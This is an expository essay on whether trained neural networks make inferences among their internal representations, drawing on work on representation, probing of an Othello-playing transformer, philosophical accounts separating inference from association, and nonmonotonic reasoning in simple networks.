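# Whether trained neural networks can make inferences among their internal representations

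## Networks, their internal states, and when a state represents something

An artificial neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another over connections of different strengths. Its internal states cause one another, and training shapes which states cause which. Since the 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists have disagreed about whether any of these causal steps can be inferences or whether all of them are associations. In an inference, one state leads to another because what the first represents supports what the second represents. The strength of an association depends only on how often the two states, or the things they represent, have occurred together or earned a reward.

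Suppose that one state of a network represents that it is raining, another represents that the street is wet, and the first always causes the second. Rain is good evidence of a wet street, so a sensible reasoner would take the same step. But so would a network that had merely encountered the two together many thousands of times. Whether the network has inferred anything depends largely on what an inference is. The description also assumes that the two states represent rain and a wet street, which can't be determined from a list of numbers alone.

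### Units, weights and training

Networks of the standard kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes them, have input units that receive the data, output units that hold the result, and hidden units in between. Each unit has an activation, a number for how active it is at the moment. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly, and in which direction, one unit's activity affects another's. A receiving unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f:

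a = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

The function may map the sum to a value between 0 and 1, or set it to zero unless it reaches a threshold. If a unit for rain and a unit for an awning over the street both have activation 1, and their weights towards a unit for a wet street are 0.9 and −0.6, the sum is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the wet-street unit then has activation 0. A network state is a pattern of activation over some or all of the units at one moment. A transition is one network state causing another.

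The weights start out random, and the most common way to improve them is backpropagation. A program compares the network's output for an example with the desired output, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. After many thousands of rounds, the network often handles examples that were not in its training data. Nobody decides what the hidden units will respond to. In NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce English text, consonants and vowels each came to produce a characteristic pattern across all the hidden units, with no single unit dedicated to either category. A state for rain may likewise be a pattern over hundreds of units that also take part in other patterns.

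Training sets a network's weights, which then stay fixed, while its activations last only as long as it is processing an input. Fintan Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* therefore distinguishes the contents stored in weights from the contents of activations. An activation state could have the content "it is raining". Anything the network has learned about rain making streets wet would be stored in the weights, possibly but not necessarily as a separate belief.

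Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token's position a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector. This running sum is the residual stream, and after the last layer a final step converts it into probabilities for the next token. Because later layers receive a sum, an experimenter can read the stream at any layer or add a vector to it.

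### Four criteria for representation

In machine learning, "representation" is often a synonym for "intermediate activation", as Jacqueline Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In that sense, every internal state of a network is a representation. That sense is too broad for a question about inference, because a premise must be capable of being true or false. In this report, an internal representation is a network state that stands for something, can misrepresent it, and is used in later processing as standing for it.

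Harding takes three criteria for when a state represents something from the philosophy of cognitive science: the state carries information about the thing, the system uses that information, and the state could misrepresent the thing. She offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. Many philosophers would add that the state must have acquired its role through learning or selection. Two examples help to illustrate what each criterion requires. One is an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The other is a hidden unit that becomes active when it rains, in a network trained to predict from weather instruments whether the roads will be slippery.

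*Representation in large language models* (Cameron Yetman, 2025) defines information as mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where the entropy H(X) measures how uncertain X is and H(X|Y) measures how uncertain it remains once the value of Y is known. If it rains on half of all days, whether it rains today has an entropy of one bit. A unit that is active on exactly the rainy days removes all of that uncertainty, so it carries one bit of information about the rain, while a unit that is active at random carries none. By this definition, the strip carries information about the temperature of the room, because its curvature varies with the temperature, and the hidden unit carries information about the weather. But nearly everything carries information about something, so carrying information is not enough for representation. The strip also carries information about the season, and in Yetman's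 example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the weather carries as much information about the hidden unit as the unit carries about the weather, though nobody thinks the weather represents the unit.

Yetman narrows down which states count as representations by requiring that the system can condition its behaviour on the state in a way that fits the state's content. A person who finds the way with the map of Toronto uses its information about the streets, while a person who mops up milk with it does not. In the thermostat, the bend closes the switch, so the heating responds to the cold. The bend may also carry information about the season, but nothing in the device uses that information. Whether the hidden unit represents anything for the network depends on the weights that lead out of it. If they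 are all zero, the unit can follow the rain perfectly and still represent nothing, because no later state depends on it. Mallory applies the same test to relations between states. The distance between two activation vectors represents a relation between two things only if some operation in the network uses that distance, as he thinks attention heads do.

A representation can also be wrong, which a simple causal account cannot explain if it says that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose rain activates the hidden unit, but so does a neighbour's hose pointed at the rain gauge. On this account, the unit represents rain-or-hose and is right both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, following Jerry Fodor, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as a problem that any theory of representation must address. The usual response appeals to the state's function.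 Renne Pesonen's *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* explains that teleosemantic theories count an error as a malfunction of a system whose job is to produce or consume representations. Pesonen adds that after decades of research these theories still leave content indeterminate even in simple cases. The thermostat is such a case. If someone holds a candle under its strip, the heating goes off in a cold room. The strip is wrong if its job is to indicate the room's temperature, but right if its job is to indicate its own.

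Harding's version avoids some of this by counting a state as incorrect if later processing, which treats the state in the usual way, handles the input as though it had a property it lacks. By that measure the hidden unit is incorrect on the day of the hose, since the rest of the network responds as it does in rain. Yetman's conditions do not include this criterion, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes. But an account of inference can hardly do without it, because people often reason well from false premises, and to say that a network has done so, one must be able to say that the state it started from was false.

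How a state acquired its role helps determine its function. Nicholas Shea holds that many explanations in cognitive science work because internal entities stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes that serve some function. He argues that such arrangements arise systematically in nature because of processes such as natural selection and learning. The thermostat's function comes from an engineer, who chose the strip because it bends with temperature. Training played that role for the hidden unit, keeping the weights that make it active in rain because they reduced the network's errors.

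It is less clear how far training determines what a state represents. Harding notes that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives. A model whose main task is to predict words may have states that represent the word "rain" and the words that tend to appear around it, rather than the weather. Harding avoids this problem by defining representation relative to a task that the researcher specifies. Yetman takes no position on whether the states represent text or the wider world.

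### The objection that such states only relay causes

The thermostat largely meets these standards, which is a problem because if a bent strip of metal is a representation, the word seems to mean little more than "link in a causal chain". The philosopher William Ramsey made this objection in 2017, in a passage that Yetman quotes. He argued that if every causal step between a network's input and its output counts as a representation, then the theory that minds work by representing things claims only that some internal states make a difference to the processing. He called that outlook "utterly vacuous". In the thermostat, cold bends the strip, the strip closes the switch, and the switch starts the boiler. That explains how the thermostat works, and saying that the strip represents the cold adds nothing. The same objection could be made to calling a hidden unit's state a representation, since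 the unit takes in numbers and passes on a number.

Yetman agrees that machine learning uses the word "representation" too loosely for it to be of much use, but argues that a stricter notion has explanatory value. On his account, representations make robust behaviour possible, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. He borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. Explaining this in terms of neurons and muscles would require a different explanation for each set of conditions, whereas attributing to the squirrel a goal and a representation of the space around it covers them all. Yetman allows that robust behaviour can fail. Someone who systematically holds the map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map, even though they will reliably get lost.

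A related reply appeals to structural representation, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Artiga (2024) explains that the concept is meant to pick out processes that are hard to explain without mentioning representations. The thermostat does not qualify, because the same short causal explanation covers its behavior on every occasion.

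These replies save the notion, but they do not show that any particular hidden state qualifies. What they supply is a test. The content that researchers assign to a state has to predict what the network will do in circumstances that nobody has tried, including circumstances in which someone changes the state by hand. (There are philosophers who hold that even then a network's labels do no causal work, an objection that concerns what an inference is.)

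### Looking inside a network trained on Othello

Checking what a network gets right is not such a test, because very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, formalize a common argument in computational neuroscience: if a network's results correlate with human data, the network does what humans do; they correlate; therefore it does. The argument is valid, but almost nobody would defend the conditional if asked. People can defend its converse, that a network that did what humans do would correlate with human data, but inferring the mechanism from the correlation would then be affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin also observe that researchers apply the conditional in only one direction. When a network fails on an image with alterations too small for a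 human to notice, researchers seldom conclude that it never did what humans do, and instead modify the network.

They discuss the comparison of networks with brains, but their point also applies to inference within a network. A network that outputs "the street is wet" whenever its input mentions rain may have derived this or stored the pair, and the output is the same either way.

Researchers have used the board game Othello as a case small enough to examine in detail. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the enclosed discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue transcripts of games. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens and was not given the board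 or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation of whole games, they trained another copy on data that excluded all games opening on the square C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

So the network had not memorised transcripts, but it might still have relied on a large stock of correlations between moves. To test whether it kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's states. They froze the trained network, ran games through it and recorded the activation vector at each layer. A separate program that follows the rules supplied the true state of every square (black, white or empty) at each point in the game. They trained the probe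 on 80% of these pairs of vector and square and measured its errors on the rest. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

A successful probe does not by itself show that the network represents the board. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, calls what one can infer from such a probe "less obvious", and Harding explains why. The probe's average loss puts an upper limit on H(Z|h), the uncertainty about a property Z that remains once the activation h is given. A low loss therefore guarantees high mutual information between the two. This meets the criterion of information but does not show that the network uses that information. The experimenter trained the probe on the correct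 answers, and the network's later layers may not depend on anything the probe reads, as with the hidden unit whose outgoing weights are zero.

Harding argues that to show that a network uses the information an activation carries about a property, researchers have to reduce that information, leave the activation otherwise unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. Reducing the information is difficult because researchers do not know how the later layers decode it, so they have to use probes as a substitute, preferably small and simple ones. Leaving the rest unchanged is difficult because one vector carries many kinds of information. In "The man with the children waves at us", an edit that obscures whether "man" is singular may also obscure whether "children" is plural, and then researchers cannot tell which of the two the verb depended on.

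Li and colleagues went further than blurring and changed the board state that the probe decoded from the activations. For each test, they took a partial game and chose one square, for example one with a white disc. They adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified that square as black and the others as before. They did this at the most recent move, from the middle layers to the last, because later layers would otherwise use the unaltered state again. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 such cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Errors included both illegal moves that the network ranked too high and legal moves that it missed.

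In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could reach. The average there was 0.06 errors, against 2.59. This is the most telling result, because no transcript in the training data could have linked a move to such a position. It is also relevant to the criterion of error, because the edited state misrepresents the game that the network received, and the predicted moves are the right ones for the false board.

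A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the board had seemed hard to read because researchers had labelled the discs by colour. The network predicts moves for black and white in turn, so the next move depends on whose disc is on a square, not on its colour. When the squares were labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. The new labels also made the intervention simpler. Adding the direction for "mine" to the residual stream flips a disc, and the predictions then contained 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the change. Adding the direction for "empty" removes a disc, with 0.02 errors against 2.73.

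These probe scores should be judged against how well one could guess without working out which discs were flipped. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint of October 2026, Pranjal Garg trains classifiers on a summary of the moves that records who placed each disc and when, but not which discs later changed colour. He treats their accuracy as a floor and measures how much of the gap between that floor and a perfect score a probe closes.

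| Labels for a square | Probe | Best accuracy in Nanda and colleagues | Accuracy in Garg | Floor without flips | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 75.0% | 74.5% | 80% | none |
| black, white, empty | nonlinear | 98.7% | 89.2% | 80% | 45% |
| mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.6% | 98.6% | 81% | 92% |

Garg trained his probes on far fewer positions, which explains at least part of the difference between the two columns of accuracies. The linear probe for black and white does worse than a classifier that has never seen the network's activations, so its 75% accuracy is no evidence that the network represents the board. The claim is best supported for the labels that Nanda and colleagues introduced, where the probe recovers nearly all of what flipping adds. Garg says that his method does not test whether the network uses any of this information.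 The evidence that it does still comes from the interventions.

Other groups have extended the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy, and that the board features they learned were very similar across models.

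By the four criteria, the Othello network's board states are a good case of representation. They carry information beyond the placement of discs, later layers use it, the states can be false, and training on legal moves gave them their role. Ramsey's objection is also weaker for them than for the thermostat. Changing one square in the represented board alters the predicted moves in a way that depends on the surrounding discs and follows from the rules of Othello. Describing the edit only as a change in numbers would not have let anyone predict those moves.

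*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work as showing that the network first updates its model of the board and then predicts legal moves from it. Since the position of the discs determines which moves are legal, the step from board to moves is at least a candidate for an inference. But Nanda and colleagues found that the network does not always follow this order. From about the thirtieth move, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete and correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, and they suspect that a simpler circuit exploits this. Interventions on the board representation still worked in those positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to have more than one route to the same prediction, and its predictions alone would not show which one it had taken.

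## What distinguishes inference from association

A position in Othello determines the legal moves, but a network that gets from the position to the moves may not have inferred them. Philosophers have tried to distinguish inference from association in machines far simpler than a transformer, where every state and transition can be seen. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that both go from "A and B" to "A", to argue that neural networks, then newly popular, were the wrong model of the mind.

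### Two machines

Two machines can each derive "A" from "A and B". The first is a network of labelled nodes, each of which is a unit or group of units with a content. When the node labelled "A and B" becomes active, it excites the node labelled "A". The second machine, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call classical, writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, the machine writes P. P and Q can be any expressions, however long, so the machine also derives "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)".

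Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that both machines draw an inference, but they think the network does it differently. On the tape, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A" as a part, and the rule detaches it. The node for "A and B" has no such part. They argue that causal connection is the only basic relation among a network's nodes, so anyone who knows how activation and inhibition pass between them knows everything about how they are related. The labels suggest a further relation, because "A" is part of "A and B", but they do not affect how the network operates. Relabelling the two nodes "salt" and "pepper" would leave every transition the same. Changing the symbols on the tape, by contrast, changes what the classical machine does, even when the new symbols have the same meaning. "Not (not-A or not-B)" is true in the same circumstances as "A and B", but it does not have the form "P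 and Q", so the rule does not apply to it.

As that example shows, the tape machine responds to the form of its expressions and not directly to their meaning. Its symbols can be reinterpreted too. If everyone agreed to read the "and" on the tape as "or", the machine would run exactly as before, but it would now go from "rain or snow" to "rain", which is a bad inference. So the point about labels cannot by itself show that content matters in one machine and not in the other. The tape machine's advantage is that its designer has matched form to meaning, so a process that responds only to form still reaches conclusions that the premises support.

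What a network's states represent may make a difference to what it does, even though the labels on its diagram are written by a researcher. Whether a state represents a black disc depends on the information it carries, how later layers use it and what training selected it for, so a researcher who labelled it as something else would be mistaken. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that the networks they criticise have states with content. Their objection still holds for the step from one state to another. If a node has no internal structure, nothing about the "A and B" node explains why it should excite "A" and not "C".

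Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that labels can affect how a network is wired. In their example, a theorem-proving network by Ballard (1987), a mechanical procedure takes a set of labels and returns the connections. They reply that this influence ends before the machine starts to reason. That is true of the labels, but it leaves open whether the reason a connection exists helps make a transition across it an inference. The answer matters for trained networks, whose connections Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute to the statistics of the networks' experience.

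An inferential relation holds between two contents when one entails the other or gives evidence for it. The step from "A and B" to "A" is an entailment. It is truth-preserving, which means that the conclusion cannot be false if the premise is true. Rain is evidence of a wet street but does not guarantee one. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede in a footnote that strict truth-preservation is only the best-understood case, and that mental processes might instead preserve warrant or plausibility, or simply avoid being arbitrary with respect to meaning.

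The philosopher Robert Cummins held that an explanation of a cognitive process must show why the process respects reasons. The tape machine's process respects reasons because "A and B" is true only if "A" is true, and the machine's rule detaches "A", which is part of the expression. In the network, the weight between the two nodes explains why the second becomes active, but it would explain this equally well if the second node represented "not-A". Explaining why the network's step is also a good one requires looking at what set the weight.

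### How psychologists tell the two apart

Psychologists cannot directly inspect the neural connections that take a person from one thought to another, so they have looked for differences in behaviour that distinguish inference from association. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) use such differences to give an account of inference as a psychological process, leaving aside whether it justifies its conclusions. In their standard case, a person thinks that it is raining and that if it is raining the streets are wet, and comes to think that the streets are wet. They call this a bare inferential transition.

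An inferential transition from one state to another has to meet three conditions. First, both states must divide into parts in a particular right way, as a sentence divides into words. (A picture of a banana has no right way of being divided, since any piece of it still depicts some piece of the banana.) Second, a rule built into the system must apply to the two states because of how their parts are arranged. Third, no other factor may be responsible for the transition. For example, one such rule takes a thinker from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and would do the same for any other adjective and noun.

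A rule counts as built in if the system would follow it whenever nothing went wrong. The thinker need not believe or represent the rule, and could not represent every rule without starting the regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. But merely matching a rule is not enough for inference. Through association, a person might have three thoughts in a row that happen to have the forms "P", "if P then Q" and "Q", without the rule playing any part in producing the third.

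Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also require the rule to be logical, meaning that it applies whatever the thoughts are about. A system could have a fixed routine that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". If no experience could weaken the routine, it would not be an association, but they would not call it an inference either, because it applies only to that content. They take the same view of rule-based processes in early perception. On this account, ruling out association is not enough to show that a network's transition is an inference.

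Associations and inferences differ behaviourally in what breaks them. An association weakens through extinction, in which a person meets each thing without the other, but not through argument. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine an experiment that leads someone to associate Donald Trump's presidency with the eventual explosion of the sun. That person can fully accept that the two are unrelated and still think of one when thinking of the other. An inferred belief, by contrast, changes with counter-evidence. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that every yellow one was part of an elaborate prank, will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a link is not associative if no amount of extinction or counterconditioning (training in an opposing response) can affect it.

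Research on initiation rites going back to 1959 has found that people who endure a harsh initiation tend to like the group more than people who joined without one. If association were responsible, the unpleasantness should have made them like it less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the effect as an unconscious deduction. The new member believes that he is not stupid, and that it would be stupid to suffer so much for a mediocre group, so he concludes that the group is excellent. The effect disappears in people whose self-esteem has fallen, as one would expect if they no longer believed the first premise. This is good evidence against the simplest associative explanation, though the deduction itself is reconstructed from people's behavior.

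A 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe, tests the form of the step more directly. Participants read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then "p" appeared for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice, and this made them quicker to process "q". Showing "q" in the same way did not make them quicker to process "p", although the sentence had mentioned both. This asymmetry fits a logical rule, but it is evidence against an association only if associations run in both directions, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think they ideally do. Phillips, Halford and Wilson (1995), in *The Processing of Associations versus the Processing of Relations and Symbols*, define associations as one-way, giving the example of a rabbit that runs when it sees a fox but does not think of a fox whenever it runs. A one-way link from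 "p" to "q", formed while reading the sentence, would also produce the asymmetry.

The marks need to be applied with some care, because unpaired exposure is also a kind of evidence. Someone who repeatedly sees rain fall on a street that stays dry has good reason to stop inferring that rain makes it wet, and an association between the two would weaken over the same days. To tell inference from association, the person has to learn the counter-evidence some other way, for example by being told that a roof now covers the street.

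Even then, a network of plain links can imitate the result. *The Network Phenomenon* (Downes, 2009), written in 1990, describes inference as the activation of a prototype. For example, if a visitor from another planet looks like a bird, the unit for birds becomes active and excites the unit for flight. If the observer then remembers that aliens never fly, other connections suppress the expectation. The awning unit in the earlier rain example works in the same way. Fixed links of this kind cannot easily respond to new kinds of counter-evidence. A person who knows what keeps rain off a street can take a tarpaulin or a railway bridge into account without first having experienced each one together with a dry street.

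For trained networks, the two marks correspond to different kinds of change. In a network with fixed weights, unpaired exposure has no lasting effect, so extinction would require further training. Counter-evidence can also be given in the input, where it changes the activations but not the weights. Applying the psychologists' distinction to a language model therefore requires two experiments, one that retrains the model and one that puts counter-evidence in its input. Retraining might remove an inference as well as an association, since it can change whatever mechanism carried out the inference.

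### Salt and pepper, dogs and animals

Thinking of salt often leads people to think of pepper, and this is an association by all the criteria so far. The concept of salt is neither true nor false, so it cannot be a premise, and it gives no support to the concept of pepper. Nobody can argue a person out of making this link, though years of meals with salt and no pepper might weaken it.

But a small change turns the same pair into a reasonable inference. "There is salt on the table" is fairly good evidence for "there is pepper on the table", because people usually put them out together. A guest who draws that conclusion will give it up on hearing that the host is allergic to pepper. The guest's expectation and the association are based on the same statistics. A frequent pairing can therefore make one thing evidence for another, so finding that a network has learned from frequencies does not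 show that its transitions are only associations.

In the step from "it is a dog" to "it is an animal", the conclusion cannot be false if the premise is true, but the form of the two sentences does not guarantee this. They have the forms "X is Y" and "X is Z", and a mind that always went from one to the other would attribute every property it could think of to everything. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss a parallel step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured". They argue that a person infers the conclusion only by also using the thought that if something is red, it is coloured. The step then follows a general rule. Without that thought, it is an association between two related contents, even if it began as an inference and still feels like one.

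This gives Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum a testable claim, that any transition of this kind must either involve the further thought or be open to extinction. An experimenter cannot produce a dog that is not an animal, but could have people think of dogs many times without thinking of animals and see whether the transition fades. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report no such experiment. They argue for the claim on the grounds that nobody has offered another way to separate inferences of this sort from associations.

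The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has a broader view of inference, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject. He counts transitions as inferences when representational states interact on the basis of their content, so a person could infer that a dog is an animal just because of what the two thoughts mean. Suppose training has given a neural network a strong connection from its state for dogs to its state for animals, but the network has no separate state for "if it is a dog, it is an animal". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would have to call the transition an association, or perhaps a routine if it were immune to extinction. Kornblith could call it an inference, provided the transition was based on the contents of the two states. Much of what a network learns is in its weights, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's requirement would exclude many of the most likely candidates for inference.

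### The view that inference is itself associative

Mazzone (2021) argues in *An associative account of inferences* that the contrast between inference and association depends on an ambiguity in the word "associative". It can mean that a transition reflects only the co-occurrence of two things, with no representation of how they are related. It can also mean "automatic", as opposed to conscious and controlled. In neuroscience, it can mean only that a process runs on a network of nodes that excite and inhibit one another. Mazzone thinks that all inferences, including the explicit use of logical rules, are associative in this last sense.

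Mazzone's main example is a person who sees a fin above the water and imagines the rest of a shark. The shape of the fin might be linked directly to the shape of the body. Or the fin might activate a stored pattern of the whole shark, which records how its parts fit together, and that pattern might then activate the rest. Mazzone calls such a pattern a schema and compares it to the premise "if A then B" in a logical argument. The schema both causes the transition and contains the information that makes it reasonable.

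He distinguishes five things that people call inferences, and they are associative in different senses:

| Kind of transition | Reflects co-occurrence only | Automatic | Can run on a network of linked nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct link | yes | yes | yes |
| through a schema that consciousness cannot reach | no | yes | yes |
| through a schema that consciousness can reach | no | yes | yes |
| conscious, with little monitoring | no | largely | yes |
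| reflective, with a search for counterexamples | no | no | yes |

On this view, people learn logical rules late, through education, and most everyday reasoning relies on schemas for particular subjects. Mazzone supports this with the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing D, K, 5 and 8, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D on one side has an 8 on the other. The right answer is D and 5, because only those cards could break the rule, but most people choose D alone or D and 8. They do much better when a rule of the same form concerns something familiar, such as the minimum age for drinking beer.

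These results count against the idea that people have a full set of logical rules that they apply to any content. They are less damaging to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, whose main example is the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Most participants turn over the D, the card this step singles out. Their mistake is to leave the 5. Seeing why it matters requires reasoning from the absence of an 8 to the absence of a D. People might have a general rule for the easier step and rely on familiar content for the harder one.

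Mazzone is right that running on an associative network does not settle whether a process is inference or association, and Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that a network could implement a classical machine. The harder question is how to tell a schema from a direct link when both consist of weighted connections. Phillips and colleagues propose that in an association, other processes cannot access the link between two items, whereas in a relation, a symbol stands for the link, so one relation can be part of another, as in "Tom cried because John kissed Mary". They class ordinary feedforward networks as associative partly because the connection between input and output lies in weights that the rest of the network cannot access. A different design, which multiplies together the vectors for a relation and its terms, meets their standard for relations. So the distinction does not simply separate networks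 from classical computers.

### Six requirements

Across these disputes, philosophers and psychologists have proposed at least six different requirements for inference. The names used for them here are not standard.

- *Accord*: the step leads to something that the premise supports, as the step from "it is raining" to "the street is wet" does.
- *Explanation by content*: the step exists because of that support, which would not be so if a person linked rain with wet streets only because a favourite song mentions both.
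- *Generality*: the step serves any content of the same form, so that a thinker who can get from "rain and wind" to "rain" can also get from "snow and fog" to "snow".
- *Chaining*: the conclusion can serve as a premise in its turn, as when "the street is wet" leads on to "the brakes will take longer to work".
- *Revision*: the conclusion yields when the premise is withdrawn or defeated, for example when the sound of rain turns out to be a hose or an awning turns out to cover the street.
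- *Taking*: the system takes the premise to support the conclusion, as a person does who thinks "it is raining, so the street must be wet".

A transition can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The network that goes from "A and B" to "A" satisfies accord but not generality. The link formed by the song would also satisfy accord, but only by coincidence.

Philosophers disagree about which of the six are necessary. Even accord cannot be required of every step, since people often draw bad inferences, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether the logic that minds follow is a respectable one. They insist on generality, but Mazzone reserves it for the most developed kind of inference, and Kornblith's definition does not mention it. Taking is the most contested. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, defends what he calls an agential conception of inference,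 and he has argued that no causal process is an inference unless the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a built-in rule already does most of what taking is supposed to do, and that explicit endorsement is an extra. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, looks for a middle position, in which a feeling that the conclusion follows replaces a belief that it does. Inference may not even have a sharp boundary. Malmgren (2018), in *Varieties of Inference?*, describes beliefs that seem justified but do not fit neatly into either inferential or non-inferential justification.

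## Networks whose state changes obey the laws of a logic

We can check a single transition for accord by asking whether the premise supports the conclusion, but a network has too many possible states to check every transition this way. In the 1990s, a few logicians and cognitive scientists instead treated the state a network settles into as a conclusion from its input, and studied whether such conclusions obey the laws that logicians had proposed for everyday reasoning.

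### Holding a premise active

*Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 1991) gives the basic definition. A pattern of activity stands for a piece of information, and a state contains the pattern if every unit is at least as active in the state as in the pattern. To find out what follows from a pattern A, one lets activation spread until the network stops changing, while holding A's units active so that the network can't settle in a state that has lost part of A. If the settled state contains a pattern B, then A implies B by default, written A ⇒ B.

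A default conclusion is one that a reasoner draws when it has no information to the contrary. Someone who hears only that an animal is a bird will conclude that it can fly, but will drop that conclusion on hearing that it is a penguin. In deduction, by contrast, whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and they call default inference nonmonotonic because it lacks this property.

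A network of three units can behave in this way. The unit for "bird" excites the unit for "fly" with a weight of 1. The unit for "penguin" excites "bird" with a weight of 1 and inhibits "fly" with a weight of −2. A unit becomes active when its input exceeds 0.5. If one holds only "bird" active, "fly" receives 1 and becomes active. If one holds only "penguin" active, "bird" receives 1 and becomes active, but "fly" receives 1 − 2 = −1 and stays off. There are eight possible inputs:

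| Units held active | Units active in the settled state |
|---|---|
| none | none |
| bird | bird, fly |
| penguin | penguin, bird |
| fly | fly |
| bird, penguin | bird, penguin |
| bird, fly | bird, fly |
| penguin, fly | penguin, bird, fly |
| bird, penguin, fly | bird, penguin, fly |

Logicians have proposed several laws for default inference, of which three are basic:

- *Reflexivity*: A ⇒ A.
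- *Cut*: if A ⇒ B, and A and B together ⇒ C, then A ⇒ C.
- *Cautious monotony*: if A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then A and B together ⇒ C.

Cut and cautious monotony together mean that adding a conclusion to the premises it was drawn from does not change what follows. The small network obeys both laws. "Penguin" leads to "bird", and the network settles into the same state whether "penguin" is held active alone or together with "bird". The network does not obey transitivity, the law that if A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C, then A ⇒ C. Penguins are birds and birds normally fly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that penguins fly.

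Every network obeys reflexivity under this definition, because one holds A active throughout. Whether it obeys the other two laws, cut and cautious monotony, depends on how it works. Balkenius and Gärdenfors describe a network of four units that does not. The first and fourth units excite each other, so each implies the other, and the two laws then require them to have the same consequences. But the first unit also excites the second (weight 1), the fourth excites the third (weight 3), and the second and third inhibit each other (weight −10). If one holds the first unit active, the second receives its input straight away, while the third receives none until the fourth becomes active. By then the second is active and keeps the third off. If one holds the fourth unit active instead, the third becomes active first and keeps the second off.

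The problem with this network is that one input can block another. Balkenius and Gärdenfors also simulated networks with a different rule called shunting. Under this rule, excitation has less effect on a unit the more active it already is, and inhibition has less effect the less active it is. The same four units then settled into the same state whichever of the two inputs was held active, with the third unit at 0.71 and the second at 0.12. All the shunting networks they simulated obeyed the laws, though they did not prove that all shunting networks do.

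### Leitgeb's theorems

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb supplied proofs for a simpler kind of network. In the inhibition nets of Leitgeb's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, each node is on or off and the connections have no weights. An inhibitory connection blocks an excitatory connection between two other nodes, rather than a node. For any ordinary network with fixed weights and units whose outputs are on or off, there is still an inhibition net that behaves in the same way.

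Leitgeb's proof of cut and cautious monotony assumes that each input leads the net to only one settled state, wherever it starts. Suppose that holding A active leads to a state that contains B. If B is then held active as well, that state is still settled, because the nodes of B were already on and every other node receives the same signals as before. A and B together therefore lead to the same state as A alone. The four-unit network above breaks these laws because it has two settled states when its first unit is held active, and the timing determines which one it reaches.

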